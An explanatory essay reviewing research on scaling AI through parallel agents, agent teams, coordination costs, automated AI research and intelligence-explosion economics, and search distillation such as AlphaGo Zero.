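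A correct answer is useful only if somebody can pick it out. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program, separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose one answer in 100 is right, and a verifier accepts it but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The user then has about six accepted answers and a one-in-six chance of choosing the right one. A majority vote would do even worse, because the right answer has only one vote. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

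Shared errors also reduce the gain. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts overall because it has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest. After 100 attempts per problem, it will have solved about 10% of the problems, compared with 63% if it had a 1% chance on every problem. Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Random word choice makes their attempts differ, but it can't be relied on to supply a fact or method they all lack.

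*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 36 billion parameters trained on competition programming problems. One version solved about 38% of 456 hard problems on its first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard and every attempt independent, five attempts would have solved 91% of them, but 256 attempts solved only about 73%, even with a perfect verifier to pick out the successes.

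### One long attempt or several short ones

An operator with a fixed number of tokens can also use them to revise one answer repeatedly. In the sequential method that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model writes a program, checks it eight times, and rewrites it in response to a criticism if any check finds a fault. It does this for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel method, it writes up to 16 programs separately and submits the one that passes the most checks.

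The sequential method did better than the parallel method at every token budget. At 160,000 tokens per problem, it solved about 49% of the problems, compared with 45% for the parallel method. A rewrite can correct a specific mistake that a fresh attempt may repeat. But the sequential method stopped improving at about 55%, after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 of these sequences side by side raised the result to 61% but used 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many. Running them at the same time keeps the wait short.

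Choosing among the parallel programs was a large part of the difficulty. In a separate test with an earlier version of the model, generating eight programs and checking each once gave a score of 43%. Checking each program eight times raised the score to 48%, and a perfect verifier would have raised it to 54%.

Whether splitting a token budget across several attempts helps also depends on how much work an attempt needs before it makes progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. From these records, the researchers worked out how one attempt with a whole budget would compare with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it, counting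 the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Budget at which ten short attempts overtake one long one | One long attempt, largest budget | Ten short attempts, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 23,000 tokens | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 219,000 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 5–10 million | 66% | 72% |
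| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 9–10 million | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 23–30 million | 67% | 70% |

On HealthBench, ten parallel attempts outperform a single attempt once each of the ten has about 2,300 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, each needs at least 2.3 million tokens for this to happen, because an agent has to read a lot of code before it can fix anything.

When the models received no feedback, nearly all of the long attempts at the medical and expert questions ended with much of their budget unused, because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A fresh attempt could start with a different idea.

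The HealthBench gain is probably the least useful in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer above the median score as a success, and a patient with ten pieces of advice has no verifier to pick the best one.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems. If that trend continues, parallel sampling will be most useful for problems where a long attempt has stopped making progress.

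### Ten teams of ten

Agents that share what they find can do better than agents working alone. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Team members could read and post on a shared forum, but they had no leader or assigned roles. On most of the 12 tasks, the agents had 12 hours and a program scored their submissions. Only the best submission counted.

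Adding more separate agents soon stopped helping much. Taking the best result from 20 agents gave 60 to 94% of the improvement gained from about 100. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested a team that large. On each of those tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than a team of 64.

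The expected-maximum calculation used earlier for researchers explains much of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. One task was to sort the points of a network into categories. A single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 92.1 for the best of ten teams. The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. A single large team is only one draw, so it gets no benefit from picking the best.

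The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better on 9 of the 12 tasks. It doesn't give the best team size, which depends on how the average score changes with size. On the network task, two teams of 50 did better still, both reaching the maximum of 100 points.

Copying helps explain why teams raise the average, and perhaps why large ones stop improving. In one team of nine, six members resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes, and eight finished with the same score. Copying lets everyone benefit from a good solution, but it leaves fewer members looking for a different one. Several small teams are less likely than one large team to all settle on the same idea.

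There is little evidence about very large teams. Wang and colleagues ran teams of 64 and 100 at most twice per task, and members of those teams saw only unread posts and the newest 100 titles in the forum's index. A better forum might have helped. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also benefited less from teams. It gained from them on three of eight tasks and had no overall advantage on the other five.

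Doubling one agent's time on the network task from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared a forum averaged 57.4 after six hours each, which is the same total working time. But the better of two agents working separately scored 57.6, so with only two agents the gain came from the second attempt rather than from cooperation.

### Many weak agents against a few strong ones

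Wang and colleagues also compared their Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at equal cost. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four tasks out of eight:

- working out what lies underground from gravity measurements, by 29.0 points to 19.7, with 40 Qwen agents against five;
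- filling gaps in a long formal proof, by 52.0 to 47.9, with 80 against five;
- sorting the points of a network, by 86.9 to 84.6, with 30 against five;
- choosing which examples to label when training a machine-learning program.

GPT-5.6 Sol won at locating the source of groundwater pollution, placing advertisements on a grid, and writing a fast program for an AI chip. It also won, by 0.78 to 0.77, at sharing work evenly among chips.

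This is good evidence that using many agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In the formal proof, the most striking case, a single Qwen agent filled 3.5% of the gaps on average, the best of 100 separate agents filled 19%, and the best of ten teams filled about 55%. But the task suits a team unusually well, because a proof checker confirms each filled gap and the other agents can then build on it.

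The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked separately, so nobody knows how well a team of them would have done. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably include a profit, but counted only hardware costs for Qwen. When they priced both by tokens, Qwen won on six of the eight tasks.

On the network task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 83.0, higher than any Qwen result at the same cost. Qwen's teams won when the budget was five times larger, largely because four more GPT-5.6 Sol agents added only 1.6 points. It is also hard to generalize from these results because all eight tasks had automatic scores that agents could improve gradually. A problem that requires an idea the weaker model can't come up with would be a harder test.

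### What it costs to divide a job

The agents discussed so far all attempted the same task. When agents divide one job into parts, coordination can take more time than working in parallel saves. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main sources of this overhead. Each worker has to rediscover information the planning agent already had, and fitting the finished parts together takes further work.

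Overhead can make several agents working in parallel slower than one. If a job has four ten-minute parts, one agent needs 40 minutes. Four agents finish the parts in ten, but if they also spend 15 minutes learning the background and 20 reconciling their results, the job takes 45. To reduce this overhead, SquidAgent gives each worker a copy of the planner's conversation, sets shared conventions in advance, and divides work only when it predicts that doing so will save time. On nine tasks, it was on average 2.6 times faster than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

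Coordination can break down in a large group of agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which a large swarm of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its manual. In one run of an early version of the system, the agents made 68,000 changes in two hours that conflicted with each other more than 70,000 times, so Cursor paused the run. After Cursor redesigned the system, agents using the same model had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and their database passed 80% of the test queries.

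Cursor's swarm also suggests that only part of a job may need a strong model. Using Claude Opus 4.8 to make plans and a cheaper model to carry them out cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 for using GPT-5.5 throughout, and the results were similar. The cheaper model did most of the writing but relied on the stronger one for design decisions. However, Cursor was testing its own product, and the agents were rebuilding a database that somebody had already designed.

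Wang and colleagues found that their teams did worse with a manager. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average leaderless team scored 76.5. Managed workers had to wait for instructions and couldn't learn directly from one another. A plan may be more useful for building a program with many distinct parts than for repeatedly improving one answer.

Cursor also had other agents review the work. Reviewers that ran on different models or saw different information caught different errors. Varying the reviewers is therefore a practical way to reduce shared errors, although several could still miss the same one.

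### Training models to cooperate

Developers trained most of these agents to work alone and added cooperation afterwards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct a swarm. The company's technical report (2026) describes an orchestrator that decides how to split a task and can start up to 100 sub-agents. Only the orchestrator learns during this training, because if the sub-agents changed too, it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from better instructions or better sub-agents.

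An orchestrator can easily learn to do everything itself, a problem Moonshot calls serial collapse. The company therefore rewarded it early in training for starting sub-agents. Because that could encourage it to start useless ones, Moonshot also rewarded it when sub-agents finished their parts. Both rewards were gradually phased out in favour of rewarding the quality of the final answer. To encourage the orchestrator to actually save time, the company counted its steps at each stage plus only those of the sub-agent that took the most. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 30 steps plus the orchestrator's own.

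On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with a swarm of agents. But a single agent that cleared old material from its context window scored 74.9%, so most of that gain didn't require more agents. The benefit in speed was clearer. On a test of collecting many separate facts, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent.

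OpenAI has also trained models to cooperate, though it has published less about how. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises interviews with Noam Brown, who works on this at the company. He said OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown called cooperation "a very difficult thing to train".

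Training hasn't removed the diminishing returns. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did much better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up given more time. On that evidence, the extra agents mainly made the work faster.

In a September 2026 experiment by researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley, however, teams outscored individual agents on some tasks even when the individuals had plenty of time, and only a team finished one of those tasks. A lone agent may get stuck on its first approach, so giving one agent more time isn't always equivalent to adding more agents. It isn't clear how far the experiment's results generalise.

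### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force acting on it always keeps flowing smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Under C and D, a flow can break down in these two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In the claimed proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that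 shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. The proof would satisfy Clay's terms but leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. These agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Each agent averaged about three messages an hour and 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a language model. One agent writing at that rate would need about 100 years to produce as much text.

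OpenAI published a 165-page proof and a Lean version, which took another 17 hours. Nobody had independently verified the result when OpenAI announced it, and mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches Clay's problem. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains that Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Official recognition therefore can't come before September 2028.

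Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show how much the 10,000 agents contributed. OpenAI never ran the same model on the problem with fewer agents, because runs with thousands of them are expensive. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave most of the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." That is an informed opinion, but to test it, OpenAI would have to give older models the same number of agents.

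Estimates from other swarms give a rough idea of how long fewer agents might have taken. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the speed of a GPT-5.6 Sol swarm rises with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many agents would work only three to five times as fast. If that held here, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days, and one agent between one and about six years. A lone agent would need far less than 100 years because it wouldn't duplicate anyone's work. But Ord's estimate is for a different model, and the one-agent figure assumes that a single agent could have found the proof at all.

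The run is also the one success from a larger effort, in which OpenAI tried the model on several of the Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that people elsewhere had solved major problems, and two researchers had in fact settled a related question about the Euler equations. To isolate the gain from using more agents, OpenAI would have to run the same model several times with 1, 100 and 10,000 agents, on problems chosen in advance.

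## Would millions of artificial researchers speed up research in proportion?

A company that can run 10,000 agents on one proof could run millions on research, including research on how to build better AI. If they sped up research in proportion to their number, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast. Economists have an equation relating the number of researchers to the rate of progress, but people disagree about which numbers to put into it.

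### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how people now apply it to AI. Written in terms of percentage growth, it is

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the number of researchers, δ is how productive each one is, and A is the level of technology they have reached. For AI software, A can stand for how much useful work a given set of chips does.

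The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones took it to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". To double the rate of progress, a field needs 2^(1/λ) times as many researchers:

| λ | Researchers needed to double the rate | Speedup from 1,000 times as many researchers |
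|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 times |

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. People tend to discover the easiest ideas first, so later improvements take more work. If β is 1, then each time a technology becomes twice as good, the same researchers improve it half as fast in percentage terms. If λ is 0.5, the field then needs four times as many researchers to get back to its old pace.

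*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress, according to the summary by Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

### Researchers who make more researchers

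Research on AI software differs from research on crops because it can increase the number of researchers. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists often use the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 when progress is accelerating. This can happen even when λ is well below 1. If four times as many researchers only doubled the rate of progress, λ would be 0.5. Progress would still accelerate as long as β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, was below 0.5.

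In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers, and each later doubling doubles their number again. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second and third take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so something would have to slow it down first.

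In the example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. To estimate r for real software, Eth and Davidson compare how fast the software improved with how fast the research effort grew. For computer algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain was about 28% a year, while the number of people working on them grew by perhaps 7% a year. That makes r about 4, an estimate they call questionable. For image recognition, r was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, and for computer chess it was 0.8.

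After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures leave out, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which may explain some of their progress. Their best guess therefore includes values of r at which progress either accelerates or slows down.

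Software progress could still be fast even if it slows over time. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and the software becomes about 32 times as efficient in ten months.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues give a more optimistic estimate of how much automation would speed up AI research. Their estimate isn't fully independent, since Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 20 or so co-authors.

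The paper first estimates how many artificial researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about ten trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the paper's range runs from two million to 200 million. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than current models do.

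Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01 in the research equation, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as it is now after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. Chan and colleagues start their calculation from today's pace, and they say the equation breaks down for extremely large numbers of researchers because some problems must be solved in sequence. If it held from thousands of researchers to millions, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast and a year's worth would take half an hour, an absurd result that they don't claim.

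The historical data may make research effort look more effective than it is. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress may have depended on it. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure the number of researchers by counting paper authors, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. In two of their three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

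On the other hand, the model may underestimate AI researchers because it treats better software mainly as a way to run more of them. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says the model leaves out the growth of intelligence itself. Chan and colleagues add that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, making each copy more capable would speed up research more than the equation assumes.

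We can learn more about r than about λ from history. When software has improved at a steady rate, dividing that rate by the growth rate of the research effort gives r, whatever λ is. But λ greatly affects what happens next. If we keep Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 but reduce λ to 0.2 and β to 0.14, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 96% as long as the last. Progress would take about nine years to become ten times as fast, and by then the software would have doubled in quality 60 times, making it about a billion billion times better. The software would probably reach some physical limit long before then.

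### A ceiling on useful researchers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, objects to the form of the equation. It implies that with any positive λ, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes, which Trammell thinks is implausible. If λ is 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers always make progress 1,000 times as fast.

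Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them, and then repeat the process. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. The software that runs teams of AI agents is another example.

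In his model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology to coordinate them, limits the effective research effort. If a company has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, adding another million achieves nothing. The company needs better ways of organising them, and the research to find those is limited in the same way.

A company can't avoid the ceiling by trying everything at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be zero or one, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. The company still has to wait for experiments, and it needs a different plan for each of its million researchers so that they don't duplicate one another's work.

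What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates, only less quickly.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

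These conditions come from Trammell's model, but Chan and colleagues' equation behaves similarly if we add a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully. When software quality doubles and this number doubles too, progress becomes 31% faster. If the number rises by only 80%, progress becomes 13% faster. At 65%, the speed doesn't change, and below that progress slows. So a fairly small shortfall in coordination could stop the acceleration, even with their very high λ.

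Past growth rates don't show how high the ceiling is. Trammell thinks ways of organising research have usually improved fast enough that the main constraint was a shortage of researchers. If he is right, the ceiling would barely show up in the historical data, but a sudden jump to millions of researchers could still hit it. This also makes his objection hard to test against history.

### Why AI researchers may be easier to coordinate

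Human researchers need years of education before they can contribute, and more time to learn how a new team works. A new copy of an AI can start with the same training and information as the others. Copies can also share code, experiment records and results in a form they can all use immediately. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling considerably. But he expects most of this gain to come only once, after which the number of researchers could catch up with the new ceiling.

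AI researchers are also unlikely to leave and start a rival company, which he thinks could speed up progress a great deal.

Artificial researchers' similarity to each other is a disadvantage when they need different ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. AI teams might then become more diverse than human ones.

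Even small teams of AI agents can currently settle on one approach too soon. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that trained a small language model for 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000. Their version scored 67.3 on the main set of tests, compared with 66.5 for the developer's released version. The agents achieved this by recombining known methods, and they converged early on a single recipe. A thousand more copies might have refined the same recipe, though nobody tested this.

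Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He objects that people have inferred when it will happen from equations that omit one of the factors the timing depends on.

### Weaker than a power law

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks extra agents help much less than the usual models assume. In an October 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he argues that the best evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, doubling the number of agents always adds the same amount to their output instead of multiplying it. Naam accepts that many agents can finish work sooner, but doubts that they help much with harder problems.

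If research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, progress would eventually stop accelerating. Suppose a group of researchers produces ten units of work a month, and each doubling of the group adds one unit. Suppose also that the group doubles in size each time software doubles in quality, but each doubling in quality takes 10% more work than the last. After ten doublings, the group is 1,024 times as large but produces only twice as much work, 20 units a month. The next doubling in quality takes 2.6 times as much work as the first, so progress is about a quarter slower than at the start.

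Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments increase as some power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, the lowest value in the table above. But tokens aren't researchers, and the supply of computing power may have limited the number of experiments. The experiments may also have become larger or better, which a simple count wouldn't show.

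In an earlier post, from September, Naam estimated that AI's effect on its own improvement would need to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. He also questioned whether current agents should count as researchers. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. This is a serious objection to counting 20 million researchers today, but it doesn't apply to Chan and colleagues' scenario, which begins once AI matches human experts.

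### Test scores and research output

Many experiments with agents measure test scores, which can make the returns to adding agents look weaker than they are. Suppose a test has ten tasks, each needing ten times as much work as the one before. A team that grows tenfold and does ten times as much work solves only one more task. Its score rises logarithmically with its size, even though the work it does rises in proportion.

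Eth and Davidson also expect logarithmic returns when the problems in a field vary enormously in difficulty. But they assume that each solution multiplies the quality of AI software, so a steady supply of solutions produces exponential growth. This answers only part of Naam's case, because he is concerned with how much people gain by working simultaneously rather than with the total work done over time.

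An experiment with up to 1,024 agents shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs, including the document converter pandoc. One agent's version of pandoc passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 50.9%, and 1,024 agents' version passed 55.1%. The first seven doublings of the team added an average of about 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added 1.4 each. On this measure, returns are weaker than logarithmic, as Naam suggests.

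The same experiment looks more favourable if we measure time. A team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the 30-minute check, while a team of eight first did so at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4. At that rate, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress about 16 times as fast, which is a substantial gain but far from proportional. The estimate is rough because of the gaps between checks, and rebuilding a program is easier to divide than most research.

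Better organisation can also improve the results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of running AI researchers on several tasks, including making small programs for AI chips run faster. On those programs, agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles produced code that took 2 to 28% less time to run than code from agents working separately, and 1 to 34% less than code from agents that shared findings but had no roles. The second range extends higher than the first, so in at least one case sharing without roles was worse than not sharing at all. This fits Trammell's view that coordination is a technology people can improve, but it doesn't show whether better organisation would raise λ or just make teams of every size somewhat better.

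*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on Noahpinion, summarises several arguments that look at AI companies' overall progress rather than at teams of agents. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, METR, which tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to major proofs in about three years.

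METR's estimate is evidence against very weak returns to AI labour as a whole. But it relies on data that outsiders can't check, and it doesn't separate the effect of running more agents from the effect of having better ones.

### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes an experiment to find out how many AI agents can usefully work on a research problem at once. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and measure how much progress each group made. He suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Beyond some number, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Experimenters could then improve the agents' tools for working together and measure how much that number rose.

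In a long project, progress can slow because the team is too large or because it has already found the easy improvements. Giving every group the same starting point and the same amount of time helps to separate these two causes.

*Agensh* follows much of this design, with the same time limit for every team and a wide range of team sizes, but its agents copied the behaviour of existing software rather than discovering anything. *AutoScientists* (2026), which came out before Trammell's proposal, used a task much closer to the one he suggests. Its agents tried to improve the training of a small language model through experiments that each took five minutes on one chip. They formed three teams, which worked on the model's design, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its parameters. But the study tested one way of organising agents and did not test how progress changes with their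 number.

Another earlier paper, *AIRA_2* (2026), gives a formula for predicting a research system's score from the number of agents and the time they have. The formula contains the logarithm of the number of agents and levels off at a perfect score. Its developers chose it partly because they wanted a curve with diminishing returns and a maximum, so a good fit would be useful for planning but wouldn't show that research output has to follow a logarithm.

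Trammell's longer paper also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. Separate teams could have found two improvements at the same time if each works equally well without the other, but if one helps only after the other is in place, people probably had to find them in order. *AutoScientists* reports seven improvements spread across different parts of the training program, so some may have been independent. Researchers could check by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the others still helped.

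## Can fast or parallel search be turned into better judgment?

Distillation trains a model to give immediately the answers that a slower or larger process reached. For example, a company that runs a million agents on research problems can keep their best answers and train the next model to give similar ones at its first attempt. If this works well enough, running models faster or in greater numbers could produce a model with better judgment, which could then start the next search from a better position.

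### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. A model looks at a problem and proposes several next moves.
2. A search follows up the proposals, compares where they lead, and settles on a choice that is usually better than the model's first one.
3. The computer stores the problem together with the improved choice.
4. Once it has stored many of these pairs, developers train the model to give the improved choices immediately, without searching.
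5. The search begins again, now guided by the better model.

Suppose a game offers ten possible moves in every position. A search that looks five moves ahead examines 100,000 (10^5) positions. If training works perfectly, the model's first choice becomes as good as the search's choice. Another five-move search that uses this improved judgment to evaluate the positions it reaches should then be about as good as a ten-move search. After ten rounds, the model's first choice would be as good as the choice of a 50-move search.

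Searching 50 moves ahead directly would require examining 10^50 positions. If each round uses a million practice positions, the ten rounds together examine only 10^12.

In practice, training never preserves every gain. The model has a fixed number of parameters, so it has to compress millions of searches into general habits, and some good moves depend on details that only calculation reveals. Learning new positions can also damage what the model learned from old ones. Suppose that in each round it keeps only 80% of the total depth it is trying to learn:

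new depth = 0.8 × (old depth + 5)

| Rounds | Depth if training preserves everything | Depth if the model keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 moves | 4 moves |
| 5 | 25 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.9 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 20 |

When the model can look 20 moves deep, search reaches 25, but the model keeps only 80% of that after training and returns to 20. More rounds don't improve it. If the model instead lost only a fifth of the new depth each round, it would keep gaining four moves a round. Whether the model keeps improving therefore depends largely on whether later training damages earlier learning.

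### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network began with random settings. For each position, the network gave every legal move a probability and estimated the chance of winning. A search then ran 1,600 trials, using more of them on the moves that looked best so far.

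Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search spent 400, 1,100 and 100 trials on them. Training would push the network's probabilities towards 25%, 69% and 6%. Training also used the winner of each game to correct the estimates of who was ahead.

After 40 days and about 29 million games, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. Taken literally, the gap means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, though Elo ratings aren't reliable over such large differences.

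The network's rating without search shows how much judgment it had absorbed. It was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which was rated 3,144 and searched ahead using 176 graphics chips. But even after 40 days of training to copy its own searches, the network was more than 2,000 points weaker without search than with it.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine who won, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Every game a program plays against itself also has a winner it can learn from, even when both sides play badly.

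### Trading training against search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. Jones used AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a 9-by-9 board, ten times as much computing during training could replace about 15 times as much computing during play, until there was no search left to remove. At that rate, a network would need about 200 times as much training to do without a search of 512 positions.

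Training takes more computing at first, but its benefits apply to every later game. Suppose training a player takes a million units of computing and each move takes 15. Training it ten times as much takes another nine million units but saves 14 per move, so it reduces the total computing used after about 640,000 moves. Jones had expected search to need much less computing than training, since search has to improve only one move at a time while training has to improve play in every kind of position.

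In Hex, a player with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computing and the highest number won. Hex players may therefore improve mainly by having more strategies to choose from, as if they had made more attempts. He allows that the match may be a coincidence.

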